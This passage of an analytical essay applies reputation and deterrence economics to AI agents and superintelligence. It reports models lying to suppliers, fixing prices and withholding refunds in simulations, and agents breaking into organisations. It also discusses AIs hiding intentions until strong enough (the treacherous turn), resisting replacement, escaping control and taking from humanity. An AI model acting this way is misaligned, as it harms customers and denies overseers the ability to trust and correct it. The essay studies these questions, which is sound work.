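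An honest newcomer goes through the same four months and gives up $200 of income. Its customers lose too, since they would have been happy with larger orders. These losses arise because sellers can change names, and they remain even if the convention works so well that hardly any sellers do.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two remedies. The first is a fee for each new name. In the example, $160 is enough to let customers trust newcomers from the first day, but a seller who expects to earn less than the fee stays out of the market. The second is a free name that can't be replaced. An intermediary gives each person one name for a particular market and uses encryption so that even the intermediary can't tell whose name it is. People stay anonymous but can't start again under a new name.

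Applying the second remedy to AI agents requires deciding what counts as one person. If every copy gets its own name, an operator can have as many names as it has copies. The names therefore have to belong to something the operator can't copy, which in practice means a person or a company. However, people can set up companies fairly cheaply.

### Cashing in a good record

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a reputation has two parts, each scored from 0 to 1: how good an agent's ratings are and how long a record supports them. In their numerical example, an agent attracts a share of the maximum business equal to the square root of the two scores multiplied together. An agent with perfect ratings but only 4% of a full record therefore gets 20% of the maximum business.

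Each period the agent either works honestly, and decides how much effort to put in, or grabs part of the money it is handling and starts again with poor ratings and a short record. If records change very slowly, it does at least as well by staying honest when

f × v/(1 − d) ≥ g × v − K + R

Here v is the business it handles each period, f is the share it earns as a fee, and g is the share it could grab. K is the cost of restarting, R is the present value of what it earns afterwards, and d is the discount factor.

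In their baseline, f is 6% and g is 70%. If the maximum business is $10,000 a month, K is $500, and a restarted agent gets $100 of business and $6 in fees a month. If d is 0.9, R is $54.

| Business handled per month | Value of staying honest | Value of grabbing and restarting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $600 | $254 |
| $4,460 | $2,676 | $2,676 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

The agent is honest while it is small and steals once it handles more than $4,460. Each extra dollar of business brings a monthly fee of 6 cents, which adds 60 cents to the value of honesty over the agent's whole future, but it also adds 70 cents to the value of theft. An agent with perfect ratings reaches $4,460 with only a fifth of a full record, so customers who choose the best-rated agents would send their money to the ones most likely to steal it.

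This depends heavily on how patient the agent is. It never steals if its discount factor is above about 0.914. At 0.95, for example, an extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of honesty. A business that plans to last for years is far more patient than that, but an agent that cares only about its own run and expects its operator to replace it within a year might not be. The calculation also assumes that a restarted agent never grows, so it understates the value of restarting.

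Suppose the agent has to deposit 10% of the business it handles and forfeits the deposit if it steals. If it handles $10,000 a month, theft is now worth $5,551 and honesty $5,700, so the agent stays honest. But the deposit also makes honesty less valuable, because it ties up $1,000. If the agent could have earned 3% a month on that money elsewhere, it loses $30 of its $600 in monthly fees even though it never steals.

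Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit can also reduce an honest agent's effort and never increases it. Good work attracts more business, but each extra dollar of business earns less when the deposit is larger, so the agent has less reason to do good work. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. Paying interest on the deposit would also help.

An agent that cheats doesn't always want a new name, because an old one with a thousand good ratings and one theft on its record may still bring in more business. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, agents generally find stealing worthwhile in more situations when they can keep their old record than when they have to start again. Closing a cheat's account deters stealing more than adding one bad rating does, even if the cheat can open another account the same day.

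### Registries for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote it, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. The standard has separate registries for agents' identities, customers' ratings and independent checks of agents' work.

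Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. A cheat could therefore buy an honest agent's record instead of building one. The owner can also put a different model behind the same name. If an operator switched from GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, its agent would lie to suppliers but keep the ratings that the honest model had earned.

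Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found many registered agents but few working ones. By 13 May 2026, people had registered 173,473 agents on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed any service. The registry for independent checks had not yet launched on any of the three blockchains.

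The ratings are even less useful. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it without having been a customer, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening another account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, posting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, and a single top rating is enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100.

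Ruining a competitor is just as easy, because the registry averages the ratings and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. An earlier draft of the standard allowed only scores from 0 to 100 and let agents decide who could rate them. Those rules would have made sabotage harder, but the second would also have let a dishonest agent refuse ratings from its victims.

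Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers had first got their money and found that 59% to 91% of them, depending on the blockchain, shared a source with other reviewers. They treat this as a sign of coordination, though some honest reviewers may also share a source, for example if they bought their first coins from the same exchange. But many of these reviewers also gave the same scores to long lists of agents, which customers don't usually do. Without these reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have none.

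Few AI agents have much business to lose yet. The median agent in Xiong and colleagues' payment data for Base had received 70 cents. A profit-seeking agent that would lose only 70 cents of business if exposed will still cheat for a dollar, however good the rating system is.

Later counts look similar. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of the roughly 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June had never received a rating. In October the tracking website ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of them with a readable description. It also counted 572,437 addresses that had made an agent payment, about 59% of them only once. Customers who pay only once can't punish a cheat by leaving, though some of them may have returned under a new address, since customers can change names easily too.

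### Tying an agent to its owner

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, so that whoever deals with it can look up information about it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues added identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company legally responsible for them. A cheated customer then knows whom to avoid and whom to sue, even if the agent is renamed.

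*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should cover its operator, the version of its model, the money it may spend, the tasks it may do and evidence of its past behaviour. Including the version would let customers see, after the switch from Astra to Sol, that the agent with the good record was gone. But an honest operator would also lose part of its record every time it upgraded to a better model.

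In late 2026, systems for identifying AI agents are mostly still plans. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a way to tie agents to internet domain names and security certificates, but the specifications are drafts. A domain name also costs only a few dollars a year and doesn't necessarily reveal who owns it. In July, Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026) reported that Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, was joining a project to let people see who is behind an agent.

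### When one copy is caught

The ability to copy an AI has so far made reputation weaker, but copying can also make reputation stronger. If one copy of a model cheats, customers have reason to suspect the thousand other shops that use the same model, whereas they learn little about other shopkeepers when one human shopkeeper cheats.

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) studies groups, such as a company's staff or a country's officials, in which outsiders see only part of each member's record. Outsiders therefore also judge members by how the group has behaved. In a group with a bad name, even an honest member gets little trust and so has little reason to stay honest. New members inherit the bad name and tend to become dishonest too. Tirole shows that distrust can persist long after the people who caused it have left, and that a short campaign against corruption may not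 end it.

Members of such a group are tempted to leave good behaviour to others, because each bears only a small part of the damage to the group's reputation. The ten vending machines whose customers couldn't tell them apart had this problem. Copies of one model are different if they all reason alike, because one decision then determines what they all do. Suppose a thousand shops use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of being exposed if it withholds refunds. A shop that does this alone probably won't be exposed, but if all thousand do it, the chance that at least one is exposed is over 99.99%.

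However, copies of a model don't behave identically. Claude Opus 4.8 formed cartels in only some of its simulated runs. Erlei and Meub's sellers all used GPT-5.1, but those instructed to care about fairness under-treated far fewer customers. So when a copy cheats, customers can't be sure whether to blame the model or the operator that wrote its instructions.

To judge a model by its conduct, customers need to know which model a shop uses. Someone buying a bottle of water usually doesn't, and the shop has little reason to tell them after a scandal. Operators do know, so a model's reputation depends mainly on what they think of it.

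### What the developer stands to lose

The developer seems to have the best reasons to prevent cheating. It decides how to train the model, it receives none of the withheld refunds, and it loses $10,000 a month if all thousand shops leave. At a discount factor of 0.95, an operator that faces a 1% chance of losing $80 a month will turn down a gain only if it is no more than about $15. A developer that cared about its fees would train the model to pay every refund, provided that operators would leave over unpaid ones.

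But operators are the developer's customers, and they make money from withheld refunds. Andon Labs announced its results for Claude Opus 4.8 under the heading "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". An operator comparing models might read that as a reason to stay with Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and earned more. The new model's honesty would then help the developer's reputation with the public but hurt it with operators. The two reputations needn't conflict, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Still, a developer whose honest model earned less would have to choose between its reputation with the public and its reputation with the operators who pay its fees.

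Developers have known about the misconduct. Anthropic published Opus 4.6's reasoning about the $3.50 refund in the model's system card. A company that only wanted to avoid bad publicity would be unlikely to do this, though Anthropic may hope that openness will earn it trust, and Andon Labs was likely to publish its findings anyway.

It is much less clear that the publicity changed later models. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 went back to lying and price-fixing. Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices but still lied. If Anthropic had corrected the problem because of the reports, the correction should have lasted. The pattern looks more like a side effect of other changes in training than a steady response to criticism, though Anthropic could also have tried to respond and found that honesty is hard to train.

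Developers reacted faster to real break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures slowed both companies in a race with their competitors.

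Fear for their reputations could explain this, but so could fear of the law. A break-in is a crime when a person does it, and its victims may be able to sue. Axios reported that a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack opened in September, and that the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into the large AI developers before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. A pause reassures customers, regulators and judges. Each threat also increases the other, because angry voters make new laws more likely and lawsuits bring out documents that damage a company's reputation.

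Misconduct in a simulation comes closer to separating the effect of reputation from that of legal liability, since no real customer loses money and nobody can sue. Developers had mainly their reputations to worry about, and their models improved only unevenly. Opus 5.5 reliably stopped only one kind of misconduct, forming cartels, which is also the conduct most likely to get a real operator prosecuted.

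## Would reputation restrain an AI stronger than the people it deals with?

Developers worry about prosecutors, customers and critics because each can harm a company. These groups might be unable to harm a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every task. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that such an AI could still have selfish reasons not to take everything people own.

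Thompson imagines an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as it can and gives human welfare no weight (w = 0). It needs zinc, which people own, and stealing zinc is cheaper than buying it. Thompson removes people's defences one at a time and works out what the AI would do.

| People's position | The AI's options, best first | What a patient AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They can punish theft | Steal unpunished; buy; steal and suffer the penalty | Buys, if it believes they will punish it |
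| They can only move to a rival AI | Take everything; take part; take what is left after people move; buy | Takes part |
| They can't move | Take everything; take part; take from reduced output; buy | Takes part |
| They can only refuse to produce | Steal a full stock; buy; ignore people; steal a tiny stock | Pays in advance |

### Taking less than everything

In the first case, people can punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. They will do this only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft would cost them $50 million and punishing it would cost $20 million, they would punish it, so an AI that can work this out buys its zinc instead of stealing it. If punishment would cost $80 million, they would not punish the theft, so the AI steals. In Thompson's example, people make this decision only once. People who expected more thefts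 might punish the first one at a loss to deter the others, as the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model fights its early competitors.

In the second case the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, T the smaller amount it can take in each period without driving people away, and s what it gets per period after they have moved. The AI takes only T when

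d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where d is its discount factor. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI restrains itself as long as d is at least 2/3. At 0.95, taking 40 in every period is worth 800 to it, while taking everything is worth only 290.

This is the same deterrence condition, but here the AI is certain to be exposed. If it robs people, it gains 60 now and loses 30 in each later period, because people expect it to rob them again. So reputation can restrain an AI that no government could punish, provided it has competitors. If superintelligences formed a cartel, as the agents in Vending-Bench Arena did, people would have no competitor to switch to.

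In Thompson's third case, the AI is stronger than the people it deals with and takes a share of what they make, like a tax. If it took everything, they would have less reason to produce, so its later takings would fall from T to s, and the same inequality applies. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a bandit who permanently controls a territory robs its inhabitants less than passing bandits do.

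In both of these cases the AI takes from people without paying, though it takes less than it could. Thompson compares it to a rational autocrat and accepts that it might enslave people, though he expects a patient owner to limit pollution and to provide health care and education if they raised output. But such an AI protects people only for their output, so it has no reason to keep someone alive who is too old or ill to work, or to prevent pollution that kills people shortly after they retire.

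In the last case the AI has only one chance to steal, perhaps because several AIs claim the same people and it can't count on coming back. Thompson takes the answer from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People make only as much zinc as they need themselves, so there is hardly anything to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay before they produce it. If the purchase is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people to pursue another project is worth 30, the AI will buy if its discount factor is at least 0.6.

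Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, but in his own payoffs, people who are paid in advance do as well as people who can punish the AI. He leaves out the AI's option to take the payment back once it has its zinc. That could change the result, unless the AI had paid with something it couldn't recover, such as a cure for a disease.

All three cases without punishment need a patient AI. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that lives forever may still be impatient. If it can double its resources every period by investing them, a dollar next period is worth 50 cents to it today, so d is 0.5 and it takes everything at once. With the numbers above, it would do the same at any return over 50% per period.

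### If the AI could use people's resources itself

In Thompson's model, the AI gets less when people stop producing, because nobody else makes the zinc. Suppose we extend his model so that the AI could remove people and run their mines, land and power stations with its own machines, earning R per period. R then replaces s in the condition.

| What the AI earns without people (R) | Smallest discount factor at which it restrains itself |
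| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Patience stops protecting people once R reaches T. Above T, it makes them worse off, because a more patient AI cares more about the extra income in later periods and would spend more on machines to replace them. If R is 50, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would spend up to 250, and one with a factor of 0.99 would spend up to 1,050.

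Slave owners faced a similar calculation on the Caribbean sugar islands, where their self-interest protected enslaved people only as far as replacing them was expensive. On most of the islands, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births while slave ships kept arriving, since many planters found it cheaper to buy new workers than to keep the ones they had alive.

Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage. Even if the AI makes zinc better than they do, its computing power may be worth more on other work, such as interstellar engineering. The law professor Peter Salib gives an everyday example in Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Alice, the world's best tax lawyer, charges $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour but charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the job herself would cost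 her $1,000 in lost fees.

Filan objected that the wage the AI is willing to pay may be too low to live on, and that explaining a job to a person may take the AI more effort than doing it. Even someone sweeping around its servers might need to be told that only a certain kind of broom may touch some parts. Salib agreed that either could happen and said that economists should study how likely they are.

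Another difficulty is that comparative advantage concerns people's work, not the resources they use up. Suppose a woman's work is worth $5 a day to the AI, but the AI could earn $8 a day from the land and electricity that keep her alive. Employing her is better for the AI than leaving her idle, but taking the land and electricity for its own use is better still. She still has a comparative advantage, but R is greater than T. Thompson's reply therefore holds only while people live on resources that the AI has little use for.

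He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that they could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But they would need to own something that the AI wants and can't simply take.

### Promises to a young AI

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect a superintelligence to break a promise it made while people could still shut it down. In the deal they imagine, people let the AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it devotes a good part of the universe's resources to a future that people would like.

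People sometimes keep promises out of honour, even when nobody could ever punish them for breaking one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this as a by-product of repeated dealings. Our ancestors needed partners, and a good reputation helped to attract them. But the benefit came much later than the temptation to cheat, and natural selection couldn't easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. It was easier to evolve a general dislike of cheating. Training an AI is a different process, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would produce the same dislike.

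This is less clear for language models, which learn from text by people who do dislike cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI may keep its deals if its developer trained it to talk like an honourable person. They predict that it will stop as it becomes superintelligent, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. No AI has yet become superintelligent, so there is no evidence either way.

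An AI without honour would need a practical reason to keep its word, such as needing people's trust, and a superintelligence that controls the world would no longer have that reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a case in which people and an AI both badly want a deal, because a reckless developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the AI too. Even if the AI can bind itself to a promise, people can't distinguish it from an AI that is lying, or from one that sincerely misjudges what it will want later. They are like someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should refuse unless the chance that it works is at least 80%, so an honest seller may lose the sale because other sellers are dishonest. The AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind, but then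 they would have to trust the tools.

People facing certain death would be right to bet on even a 10% chance that an AI keeps its word. But an AI that knows they would accept any odds has no reason to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI has an incentive to keep its promises only if people would refuse to release one that was going to break them, which requires people to be able to tell which AIs would do so.

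### Good conduct while weak

People usually judge others' intentions by their past conduct. Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that this would be a poor way to judge an AI that could become stronger than people. While an AI is weak, people can switch it off, so even one with harmful goals has a reason to behave well. Its behavior may improve as it gets smarter, because it better understands what people want to see. Once it is strong enough to achieve its real goals despite opposition, it acts on them without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Sobel's adviser behaves similarly, telling the truth until a lie would bring a large enough gain.

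In the example based on Shulman's argument, attacking was worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success was above 60%. An AI whose chance rises from 5% to 59% behaves well the whole time. Someone who studied its record just before its chance passed 60% would see the same good behavior as years earlier.

A treacherous turn requires an AI to want to betray people before it is able to, and to hide this until it can. The agents of 2026 are bad at hiding and waiting. Claude Opus 5 wrote down that ignoring refund emails would save money, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI could still shut them down. An AI that would eventually turn on people could well reveal itself first through a smaller, clumsier betrayal. Developers would then presumably retrain it, but correcting every lapse they notice may produce either an honest AI or one that is better at hiding its intentions,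 and both would pass the same tests.

### Giving the AI something to lose

Other writers rely less on an AI's character and more on law. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that living among far more capable machines would be like retiring to a foreign country. A retiree needs the inhabitants to respect her property, whether or not they share her values. Hanson thought people would be reasonably safe if the machines kept the peace with them under the same law the machines used among themselves.

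In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) applies a similar idea to the near future. He expects some AI agents to have goals of their own before any of them could take over the world by force. The usual plan is to keep such agents under control, which gives them a reason to deceive people and escape. Barnett would instead grant them legal freedoms so they could pursue their goals openly.

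The deterrence condition shows why this might help. An AI that expects its developer to switch it off next month has no future income to lose, so the risk of being caught doesn't deter it. If the law instead lets it work for itself and it earns $10 a month, its future income is worth $190 at a monthly discount factor of 0.95. If committing a crime carries a 40% chance of losing that income, the AI turns down any crime that would bring in less than $76.

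It doesn't turn down larger ones, though. An AI that is allowed to own property could do even better by also committing a crime it expects to get away with. As it becomes more capable, it can steal more and hide it better, so G rises and p falls. Barnett's proposal is most convincing for the AIs he has in mind, which are too weak to take over, and it gives less protection as they improve.

### Trade as a reason for peace

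*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the legal argument. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of the developer's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its own goals once it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the structure that Salib and Goldstein describe.

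| What one side does | If the other keeps the peace | If the other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attacks | 5 | 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable, and people would lose whatever the AI gained from it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it. An AI could then cure a form of cancer in exchange for time on a computing cluster.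 A court could enforce a deal that small, both sides would gain from it, and they could make another the next day.

Suppose that trade adds 1 a year to the value of peace. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the peace with a peaceful partner is now worth 23 instead of 3, far more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first, since attacking is then worth 1 and keeping the peace is worth 0. Trade reduces the trust needed to avoid that outcome but doesn't rule it out. With these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice if the other side has at least a 5% chance of doing the same. If both expect trade to last only three years, that chance must be at least 54%.

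Filan asked Salib why courts are needed when a cheated customer can warn others and a lawsuit often costs more than the purchase. Salib agreed that reputation does much to keep ordinary commerce honest, but he thinks it supplements the law. Reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Someone who spends $6,000 on a home battery from an unknown merchant also wants to be able to sue. An AI without legal standing is worse off than that buyer. If the head of its developer empties its account, the AI has no legal claim, because the money always belonged to the developer.

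In Salib's example, people cheat an AI. The AI will prefer trade to war only if it expects people to keep their side of the deal, so peace depends on their reputation as well as the AI's. If people had a record of confiscating what AIs had earned, the next AI would have a good reason not to rely on trade.

### How long would trade last?

Salib told Filan that the argument fails for an AI so strong that fighting poses no risk to it. He said the argument also depends on how valuable people are to the AI. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, he said, but fighting would still cost something, and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. This is the same as Thompson's third case except that the outcome is better, and both depend on the stronger side wanting what the weaker side makes.

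Trade with a known end date is dangerous. If both sides know that people will have nothing to sell in ten years, they expect a war then. Each has a reason to attack slightly before the other does, and repeating this reasoning moves the war up to the present. Filan mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly argued that if war with the Soviet Union was coming, the United States should attack at once. Trade may also strengthen the future enemy. An AI that receives its computer chips before it delivers the cure could use the time in between to get better at fighting.

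Salib answered that both sides must see a chance of trading indefinitely. Filan asked whether it would then be better not to find out how long people will stay useful. Salib thought it is probably better to know, because people can still influence how long that will be. For example, the law could grant the first AIs their rights on condition that they accept rules that slow further AI progress. An AI might agree if it preferred a safe income to a risky attempt at getting everything.

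### Would other AIs mind?

An AI that no longer needs people may still need other AIs. Guive Assadi argues that this need could protect people even if they produce nothing and live off their investments, and he discusses the argument at length in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026). Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

The property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, by Assadi's estimate. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves. In his view they don't because everyone else would wonder who was next. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. (Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.)

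Assadi then imagines weak, medium and strong AIs. If the strong ones robbed humanity, the weak ones would conclude that they might be next and would work less or demand higher wages. Suppose people's property is worth 30 to the strong AIs, and frightened workers would cost them an extra 2 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra wages have a present value of 38, which is more than the property is worth, so the strong AIs leave people alone. Here the strong AIs' reputation with the weak ones protects a third party, humanity.

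Filan doubted that the weak AIs would feel threatened, because they do useful work and people in this scenario don't, which is an obvious reason to treat the two differently. Assadi replied that newer models will make the weak AIs useless too, and that the weak AIs will then want to keep their savings. Filan also pointed out that the strong AIs could take over the weak ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought that the weak AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that simple jobs would still need small, cheap models.

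The history of states gives some support to Filan. Investors kept buying American bonds after Congress took the Black Hills from the Lakota. They correctly assumed that they wouldn't be treated the same way. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans just as easily. But they might worry more than the bondholders did, because each AI can expect a better model to come along, while no investor in New York expected to end up in the Lakota's position.

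Assadi's argument also depends on there being many different AIs. If one model pulls far ahead and does all the work through its own copies, it no longer has to consider anyone's opinion of it.

### AIs that can inspect each other

Reputation matters because people can't see directly what someone is going to do, but AIs might be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe research at their institute, MIRI, in which simple programs played a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different languages, have never interacted before and never will again.

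Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it takes advantage of certain "suckers". A superintelligence of this kind could rob humanity and still be a reliable partner for other superintelligences. They would see that it keeps its promises to anyone able to check, and they would learn nothing new from how it treats people, so betraying people would not damage its standing.

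Inspection could also have the opposite effect. If a weak AI inspected a strong one and found the rule "rob whoever can't resist", it would know that the rule applied to it too. It could refuse to work until the strong AI adopted a different rule. But the new rule would only have to satisfy the AI that asked for it. A promise never to rob another AI would be enough, and that would not protect people.

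It is far from certain that real AIs could do any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares use proof as a stand-in for other kinds of reasoning and don't expect actual systems to rely on it. A large neural network is much harder to understand than a short program, and a strong AI might be able to mislead a weaker one about itself. Two superintelligences that couldn't read each other might instead build a third that both trusted and gradually hand power to it. AIs that could do neither would have to judge each other by past conduct, including how they had treated people.

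People could take part in such arrangements if they had their own AI to do the inspecting. They would first have to find one that reported its findings honestly.
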